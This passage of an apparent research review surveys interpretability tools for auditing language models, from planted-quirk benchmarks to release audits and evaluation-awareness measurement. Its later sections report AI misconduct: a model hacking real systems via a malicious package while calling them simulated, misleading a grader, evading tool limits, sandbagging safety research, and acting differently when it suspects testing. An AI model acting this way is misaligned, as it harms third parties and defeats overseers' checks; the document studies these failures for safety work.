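Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. For an early draft, they trained a model to give hints about a secret word but refuse to say it. The training data included no unrelated conversations, and inspection tools found the word unrealistically well. They then retrained the model with ten times as much unrelated data as secret data. After that, the inspection tools still helped in most settings, but less than prefilling, which exposed the secrets of two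 other kinds of model more than 90% of the time. The researchers point out that a model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret in its activations, in which case inspection tools cannot find it there.

A developer can also compare two versions of a model by their answers alone. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of doing this, using answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model listed the differences between the answers and summarised the common ones. In the second, the researchers ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were more active on one model's text. The two methods did about equally well. Both showed that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the first showed that its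 answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the other model.

Neither method detected that another model assumed its users were women, because the assumption never showed in the answers to those prompts. Kempf and colleagues say that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it. However, Cywiński and colleagues reliably exposed the same kind of assumption by prefilling. Their auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers, so a targeted prompt was easy to write. An auditor who doesn't know what to target has more reason to examine the model's internals.

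### The same quirk from different training

If the traces come from the way researchers plant a behaviour, other training methods should give different results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 versions of two small open models, each with about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so that differences in a tool's success should come from the training method rather than the strength of the quirk.

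The results varied widely, and the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. The most consistent pattern was that activation oracles and steering usually found the quirk less often in models made with the most realistic method than in almost any others. This method used OLMo, a base model whose developers have published all its training data. The researchers altered part of that data and repeated a stage of the original training.

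The researchers then trained 96 more models to imitate the answers of models that already had a quirk. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models. This is probably because the imitators learned from a model's normal answers, while the direct training used odd, repetitive text that left a stronger mark on the models.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide a quirk. Of eight comparisons, the oracle did clearly worse with mixing in two, clearly better in two, and about the same in the other four. This conflicts with the earlier finding that mixing weakens the trace. The difference may be partly because Szablewski and colleagues, unlike Minder and colleagues, held the strength of the behaviour constant.

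These are tiny models with trivial quirks, so we can learn little about a frontier model from the exact rates. The variation between models matters more, because if two models behave alike and an oracle can read only one of them, a good score on a single planted model is weak evidence that the oracle would find a real flaw. *AuditBench* is broader than most benchmarks, with two planting methods, but it includes no models that picked up a behaviour during ordinary training.

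### Models that explain themselves falsely

An inspection tool can seem useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to rule this out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts about each case. The decisions followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some gave no explanation, and others learned to cite a false rule based on different facts.

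An agent saw ten cases with the model's decisions and had to predict its decisions in 90 more. Its accuracy, in per cent, depended on what else it had:

| Extra information | Model gives no explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
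| SAE | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself truthfully. Otherwise, the best tool was relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the input pushes the decision towards yes or no. Relevance patching refines the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes. A plain gradient also helped, but no other inspection tool gained more than half a point.

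Zhong and colleagues found that 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores came from which fact it was scoring, and only about 2% from whether the rule used that fact. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the prompt mentioned a fact such as the car's colour, which the agent could already see.

They also derived a limit on how much any tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's decision in a new case *X*, *D* the ten examples, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. For an ideal predictor,

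gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information about the decision that the tool adds to everything else the predictor has, measured in nats. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it only repeats what the examples and the explanation already show, the gain is zero, however accurate its output.

The poor results for the logit lens may partly reflect damage to the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, checked 80 of the *Pando* models and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's score. Their written reasoning had also become easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers retrained the models on the same rules using direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This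 repaired much of the damage, and the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered most. Across 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability.

These are correlations, but they complicate any attempt to correct for unrealistic test models. Narrow training can leave traces that make a tool look too good, and it can also damage a model in ways that make the logit lens look too bad. Wang and colleagues recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back to the original:

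*W*(new) = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q* *W*(trained).

With *q* = 0.7, a weight that training had raised from 2 to 3 would become 2.7. The aim is to choose a *q* that keeps the planted behaviour and restores as much of the model's other original behaviour as possible. This recipe produced models with biases a medical model might acquire in practice, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women.

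### Behaviour that nobody planted

The most direct way to avoid artefacts of planting is to study behaviour that arose by itself. Nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour in advance, so an auditor's explanation is harder to check. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing what an explanation predicts. If a phrase in the prompt causes a behaviour, removing the phrase should change how often the behaviour occurs.

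Researchers sampled 30 answers from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompt in different ways and sampled 30 new answers after each edit. In one case, 26 of Gemma-3-27B's 30 answers said that a short function, randomNum(max, min), gives numbers from 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when it actually gives 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers made this mistake, so the misleading names had probably caused it.

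The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by at most 15. A predictor saw the conversation and the claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could also consult one inspection tool up to five times. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC scores were:

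| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Gemini's predictions were no better with any of the tools than without them, and they were clearly worse with two of the tools. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and more tool calls didn't help. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had worked on the NLA, so they had good reason to give the tools a fair chance.

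The tools changed the predictor's answers for the worse about as often as for the better. In one successful case, Gemma had recommended a program for building a chatbot that can't generate text. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention this limitation, and the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help. In another case, Gemma had filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", by copying it from an unrelated part of the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, which led the predictor to reject the true explanation.

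The NLA's descriptions covered the relevant phrase and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions included the causal link for three. With a planted behaviour, an auditor can often look for a concept that doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, which the predictor can read without the descriptions.

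Defenders of these tools often say that their real value is suggesting hypotheses, which this test doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues examined that claim using four published cases in which an NLA had helped explain a model's behaviour, including the English message that Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every case, both models named the cause within their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that an auditor investigating a known oddity will often have the right idea without the tool, and mainly needs help deciding between ideas.

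The experiment has a narrower scope than its title suggests. The researchers did not allow steering or other changes to the activations, because these would come too close to running the test itself. They also included only causes that can be changed by editing the prompt, which a developer can check by making the edit. Developers use inspection mainly for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested. The tools might do better on those questions, but there are no known answers to check their results against.

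## Developers' reports from real release audits

Developers have also used interpretability tools on models they were preparing to release, where nobody had planted a flaw. Like case reports in medicine, their accounts of successful audits show that a tool can work but not how often it does, because they leave out the occasions when it found nothing or misled the auditor. Most of these accounts also come from Anthropic, which is judging its own products.

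Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in its alignment assessment. Its researchers also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations that used them in some detail.

### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model answered in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating trivial details as signs that the user's first language was not English.

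The researchers then counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, each of which ended in a switch to a different language. The descriptions named the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began and hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random. But because all five conversations ended in a switch, the researchers can't tell from this count how well such a mention predicts one. They would also need to know how often the descriptions mention Russian when the model goes on to answer in English.

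From these early references, the researchers suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for fine-tuning and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to infer the user's "real" language from hints. The researchers later found training data that fitted this description. The match is good evidence for their explanation, though retraining the model without that data would be the decisive test. If the data is the cause, a developer can fix the problem before release.

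The researchers could get the idea from the NLA without access to the faulty data, but they needed that access to confirm it. An outside auditor with only the weights could have made a plausible guess but not confirmed it. The NLA may not have been essential for the guess, because in the later test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, two older Claude models often named the cause of this behaviour from a description of it alone.

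### A tool that returned the wrong answer

Automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output when it was surprising. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model had been told that users could not see tool outputs and that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. The answer was correct, but the user would have wrongly believed that the tool had produced it.

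An auditor would want to know whether the model meant to deceive the user. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem and returned to that figure when it answered. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to mislead anyone.

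They checked this with an **attribution graph**, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A simple version multiplies a feature's activity by the rate at which the output changes with that activity. Suppose an "ends in 91" feature has an activity of 3, and each unit raises the score of 491 relative to 492 by 0.4. The feature contributes +1.2. If an "ends in 92" feature has an activity of 2, and each unit lowers the relative score by 0.3, it contributes −0.6. Together, the two features raise the score of 491 relative to 492 by 0.6.

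These numbers are invented, but the real graph had features of both kinds. The "ends in 91" feature was active while the model read the problem, and the "ends in 92" feature was active at the tool's output. The model drew on both when it answered, but more strongly on the first.

The second method was worth using because NLAs often invent details, but it supports only part of the explanation. The graph shows where 491 came from, but not whether the model meant to hide the conflict. To judge intent, the researchers relied on where the NLA mentioned deception. They advise auditors to give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. By that standard, a mention at one token is weak evidence for any conclusion about intent, even a reassuring one. The finding changed how Anthropic described the behaviour, which now looked less like lying and more like the model trusting its own arithmetic.

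### Findings in later system cards

Anthropic continued to use these tools on later models. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead a grader when it used a forbidden macro and labelled its work macro-free. The system card also reported that emotion-like features were active while the model broke rules or took destructive actions. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported signs that the model registered reckless acts as transgressive.

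In all these cases, the misconduct was already visible in the model's behaviour. Inspection added a claim about how the model represented it, which could affect the choice of remedy. Clearer instructions may help a model that breaks a rule by mistake, but they are unlikely to help one that represents the action as a breach and takes it anyway. Anthropic released Mythos 5 after these findings.

### Other developers and Nanda's replication

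There is much less evidence about inspection at other developers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but this finding concerns the text the model writes, and Lindsey counts reading that text as a black-box method. The most informative public statement from someone at Google DeepMind is in Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, where he wrote that he would like to use the J-lens in audits of Google's Gemini models and predicted that it would be moderately useful.

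Nanda and two researchers he supervises, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, had first built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using just 25 passages of text. It worked on prompts in several languages and on prompts with typos. The results were less clear on questions with a hidden intermediate step. For "the capital city of the country that makes champagne", an auditor would want the lens to show France, and the answer to change when France is swapped for another country. Such swaps had some effect, but swapping the final answer always had more.

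Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the model's directions for France and Paris are closely related, changing one partly changes the other, and the swap doesn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could be why. He confirmed that the lens reads something real in a model Anthropic did not make, but his evidence that it reveals steps of reasoning was weaker than Anthropic's.

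The team also found that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. When the researchers steered the model away from these tokens, it became less likely to recognise a pun. Nanda calls this preliminary, but he thinks an auditor could use unexpected leads of this kind.

He would use the J-lens early in an investigation, especially in what he calls model forensics, which means finding out why a model did something suspicious that an audit or monitor caught. One of Anthropic's examples impressed him because the lens suggested an explanation he would not have thought of, that the model took a text for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack it). He considers the lens less useful for confirming an explanation, and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation. He also isn't sure that the NLA-based answers Anthropic used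 to score the lens were correct.

The computing required is unlikely to keep other developers from trying the technique. Nanda's team made a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters from four passages, in about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although they did not check it thoroughly.

### Incidents the audits had not predicted

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Incidents of this kind led it to raise its rating of the risk of misbehaviour from very low to low. They are a useful test of the earlier audits because they showed Anthropic how its models behaved outside the scenarios it had designed.

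In the worst incident, Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The model spent most of the session trying to get a malicious package onto PyPI, a public site where programmers download Python code. It eventually succeeded, and 15 outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing the internet as a simulation.

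Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder forms. For example, Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to other programs, and Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business. The audits had therefore identified the type of problem but underestimated how severe it could become.

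Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had never tested it on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a real network with signs of a simulated one and had no permitted solution. Inspecting the model's activations could not make up for this, because there were none from such an exercise. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates may overstate the danger, because an investigator model was trying to provoke misbehaviour. An ordinary behavioural test could probably have revealed the problem before release if someone had thought of the scenario.

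Anthropic also found the incidents by searching text. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. While collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that was to investigate, Anthropic noticed that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search then covered 481 million transcripts, from which a first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found nothing else as severe. NLAs are too slow for a search of this size.

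Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 suggests that inspection counted for little in that release decision. The first version was trained on a few tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on those tasks it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking users unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable.

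In explaining this choice, Anthropic mentions those tests and the employees' preference, but no inspection finding. It now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training an earlier version of Mythos 5 with more tasks that teach appropriate limits. It then scored the resulting model and Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), the new model averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1.

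### Reading the activations afterwards

Inspection had a larger role once the incidents were known. To find out whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation, Anthropic's researchers used NLAs and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. They also questioned copies of the model at different points and reran parts of the transcript with altered evidence.

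| Method | Result for Mythos 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether tool outputs came from a real system | Clearly said so in 1% of actions during the incident | 79% of outputs, when separate copies saw each one alone |
| Asking whether its actions might do real harm | 13% of answers acknowledged harm | 27% when told that the answer was private |
| Reminding it which systems were in scope, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of reruns | 90% when the reminder came last, 0% with no reminder |
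| T-lens: words of doubt, such as "perhaps", while its reasoning called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: "this is real", while its reasoning called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |

The behavioural results are stronger evidence than the T-lens and NLA results. The model could recognise evidence of a real network when shown it on its own, but almost never did so during the task. The scope reminders suggest that it tended to continue whatever it was already doing. The T-lens difference is small, and the NLA figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool also produces "this is real" in an actual simulation.

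The NLA also described some of the model's answers as attempts to justify continuing. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. But the company points out that the model was writing an argument for why its situation was simulated, so a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text.

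For a second model, used internally for research, Anthropic tried to rule out false signals. It asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it continued anyway. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison may be weak, because the group that stopped may have been only the other 15 answers to the same question. In that case, a tool with the same 5% rate in both groups would still find nothing in the 15 about half the time.

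Anthropic says the inspection evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Inspection did contribute to a change in Anthropic's public description of the incidents. In July, Anthropic had treated them mainly as operational failures and reported that Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims about the model's beliefs on what the model had written.

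The incident gives developers a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone. When Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that the actions were permitted. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Probe classifiers for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic tested. But they also flag hacking that an exercise calls for, so often that Anthropic doesn't use them in legitimate cybersecurity tests.

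The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This time the testers had enabled internet access on purpose. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test, studied the model's actions and written output, and asked it questions. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. The researchers reached conclusions much like Anthropic's,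 using methods that required no access to activations.

### Other failures disclosed in late 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed in October. It describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents. In one, covered in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case. A developer could detect all four kinds of action more easily by checking a log of the model's activity than by using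 NLAs or similar tools, though those tools might help explain why Claude took them.

OpenAI's case is harder because the misconduct looks like ordinary poor work. The company reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when coding tasks were framed as safety research, and about 16% when similar tasks were framed as capabilities research. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Developers most need inspection for problems like this, but the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues gives little reason to expect current tools to solve them reliably.

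No developer reported in these disclosures that an earlier inspection had warned of the problem. This is limited evidence against the tools, because developers had little reason to inspect a model in a scenario they had not imagined, and if a warning led them to fix a problem quietly, it might never appear in an incident report. Anthropic's failure to anticipate the severity of Mythos 5's behaviour is stronger evidence, because it had used inspection in that model's audit and knew about related misbehaviour.

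### Checking a developer's account

Outsiders can check few of these reports. Simula compared the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on Anthropic's own testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. OpenAI and Google had similar practices, and Anthropic disclosed more in some areas.

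Simula's concerns are about benchmarks and safety reporting, but findings from inspecting a model's internals are even harder for outsiders to check. A customer can send a released model the same question the developer asked, but repeating an NLA reading also requires the model's activations and the trained NLA. Nanda could test the J-lens method on an open model, but he could not use that test to check what Anthropic had found inside Claude.

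Simula also complains that the card placed bad news quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In tests reported in the card, the UK institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. This serious warning came from an outside behavioural test, though it concerned a different kind of misconduct from the later hacking.

Anthropic has made the main Mythos 5 transcript public, so other researchers can check Anthropic's reading of the model's words and actions. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can interview employees, who may share confidential information.

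## Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested

A model may behave well in a release test only because it correctly suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness." The same suspicion can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 kept describing real systems as a simulation while it was attacking them.

In one test of Mythos 5, a pharmacy system was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. In its written reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered which behaviour the test would count as correct. It decided to raise the alarm but not to act on the prescription itself. Because the model wrote down its suspicion, Anthropic could allow for it. If the model had suspected a test without writing it down, the transcript would have looked like evidence of good judgement.

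Outside testers have the same difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks meant to tempt it to cheat, but could not draw firm conclusions, partly because the model might have recognised the tests. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, this possibility was also METR's main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. The same post reports that Meta's Muse Spark named METR and Apollo, another testing organisation, in its reasoning.

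Developers can't solve this by excluding transcripts in which a model voices suspicion. Anthropic has done this when choosing case studies and acknowledges that it is far from enough. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers removed examples that showed awareness of a test, but the awareness still increased during training.

Inspecting a model's internals might reveal suspicion that the model doesn't voice, but nobody can check such a reading directly, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied how closely a situation resembled a test and checked whether the reading changed as they predicted. This method can show that the reading responds to how test-like a situation is, but not that it measures the model's level of suspicion accurately.

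### Making a situation more or less like a test

The researchers took 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the activation at each one. Another model then graded the descriptions. If any of the 50 indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, the researchers counted the transcript as a case of test awareness.

The grader had to distinguish recognising a test from describing a task. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but a description of the model analysing code did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

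That agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. If the grader wrongly flags a share *q* of descriptions, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flags is

1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰.

This comes to 78% when *q* is 3%, and is still about 10% when *q* is 0.2%. The method therefore needs a comparison with transcripts in which the model had no reason to suspect a test.

For this comparison, the researchers used seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations and several sets of real conversations. The NLA method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected that subject. The researchers treated about 5% as the noise level. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the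 model never voiced suspicion. But two flags out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 14%, so rates only slightly above 5% are weak evidence of suspicion.

They also steered the model with a vector computed from the difference between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the NLA reading and subtracting it lowered the reading, even on evaluations where the model voiced no suspicion. But steering changes the same activations that the NLA reads, so an NLA could report the added vector correctly and still fail to detect a suspicion the model formed by itself.

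Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem. For 11 evaluations, Claude made the user's messages more realistic while keeping the task the same. One multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The NLA reading fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This is the best evidence of the three, because the researchers changed only the text. But the rewriting also removed exam-like wording, which an NLA could respond to even if the model drew no conclusion from it.

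### A relative measure

These experiments show that the NLA reading tends to rise and fall with the likelihood that the model suspects a test, but not what a particular percentage means. If 20% of transcripts count as aware, the model doesn't necessarily assign a 20% chance to being tested, or believe it is being tested in exactly 20% of them. The percentage also depends on the number of tokens sampled. If signs of awareness appeared at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one sign about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

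NLA readings can understate a model's awareness that it is being tested, as they did in the blackmail test. In that test, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The NLA sometimes revealed suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not voice. In one transcript where the model declined to blackmail Kyle, a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across all the transcripts, though, the NLA method found less awareness than the model openly stated.

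Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the sample was too small, because the model wrote thousands of tokens and mentioned the test in only a few. That can't be the whole explanation, because the NLA descriptions showed no awareness even for tokens next to such a mention. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion even when the model states it, so a low reading is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

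Anthropic has used several versions of the measure in release audits. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic read the activation just before each of the model's replies and excluded scenarios that mentioned testing. It found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of replies, most of it unspoken, and could not classify another 9.4%. Some unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations. In real coding sessions, Anthropic found awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies. However, the audit scenarios involved much higher stakes than ordinary coding, and Anthropic points out that real high-stakes work might also produce more false readings.

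For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures:

| Measure | How Anthropic took it | Could it tell audit scenarios based on real coding sessions from the real sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | Share of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions showed awareness | Yes |
| Probes | Highest score on each of three probes, compared with real sessions and averaged | Hardly |
| Follow-up question | The model's own estimate, from 0 to 1, that the transcript was a test | Yes |

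All three measures gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, such as a request to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, but the correlations between them were small. They may measure different aspects of awareness, or some of them may just be noisy.

Asking the model a follow-up question is the easiest method and needs no access to activations. However, the question may lead the model to realize it was being tested, and a deceptive model could lie. An NLA processes one activation at a time, which leaves less room for new conclusions, though its output can still include made-up details. Using both methods is sensible, but when they disagree, the developer cannot tell which is right.

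More realistic tests would help only up to a point, because some scenarios are strange however well a developer builds them. A model might suspect a test even if such a scenario happened in real life, and then its behaviour in the test could still be a fair guide to how it would behave in the real situation. Anthropic can't tell whether models would also suspect a test in real situations, because it has no comparable set of real high-stakes transcripts.

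### Suppressing the suspicion

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, auditors suppress its internal representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Measuring the awareness alone doesn't show this.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 28 tokens that had appeared in the J-lens readings, including "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "benchmark", and removed the directions for those tokens from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%.

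Chance is very unlikely to explain a rise of that size. The fall in spoken suspicion is less informative, because a J-lens direction is by definition one that tends to make the model say a word. Removing the direction for "fake" could stop the model from saying "fake" without changing what it believes. After the change, the model also treated the shutdown as real in its reasoning, which is better evidence that its belief changed. Even then, it declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so suspicion was one reason for its good behaviour but not the main one.

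The 28 tokens also cover more than testing. A model that can't easily represent "fake", "sham" or "hypothetical" may reason worse about deception in general. By comparing only the altered and unaltered models, researchers can't tell whether behaviour changed for this reason or because the model's belief about being tested changed. To tell these apart, they need to suppress directions unrelated to testing and see whether behaviour changes as much.

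Anthropic included such controls in its audit of an early version of Mythos Preview. It used pairs of contrasting prompts to build three vectors, for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It scaled each vector to a tenth of the length of a typical activation, roughly the most it could use without making the output strange, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The control vectors came from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Subtracting the three test-related vectors made the model less likely to say it was being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly helping users with harmful requests. The control vectors had smaller effects or no statistically significant effect. The altered model still behaved better than unaltered versions of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

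The results for Mythos 5 were less clear. Anthropic used 200 scenarios that often led the model to voice suspicion, and suppressed the vectors at only a hundredth of the typical activation's length:

| Suppressed vector | Spoken awareness | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving differently when observed | Fell significantly | Rose significantly |
| Being monitored | No significant fall | Rose |
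| Being in a test rather than a conversation | Within the range of the controls | Within the range of the controls |
| Five unrelated control vectors | No consistent change | Effects similar to or smaller than those of the first vector |

The last row weakens the case considerably. If subtracting an unrelated vector can change misaligned behaviour about as much as subtracting the best test-related one, part of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. Only subtracting the test-related vector reduces spoken awareness, but that doesn't show that the lost awareness caused the worse behaviour.

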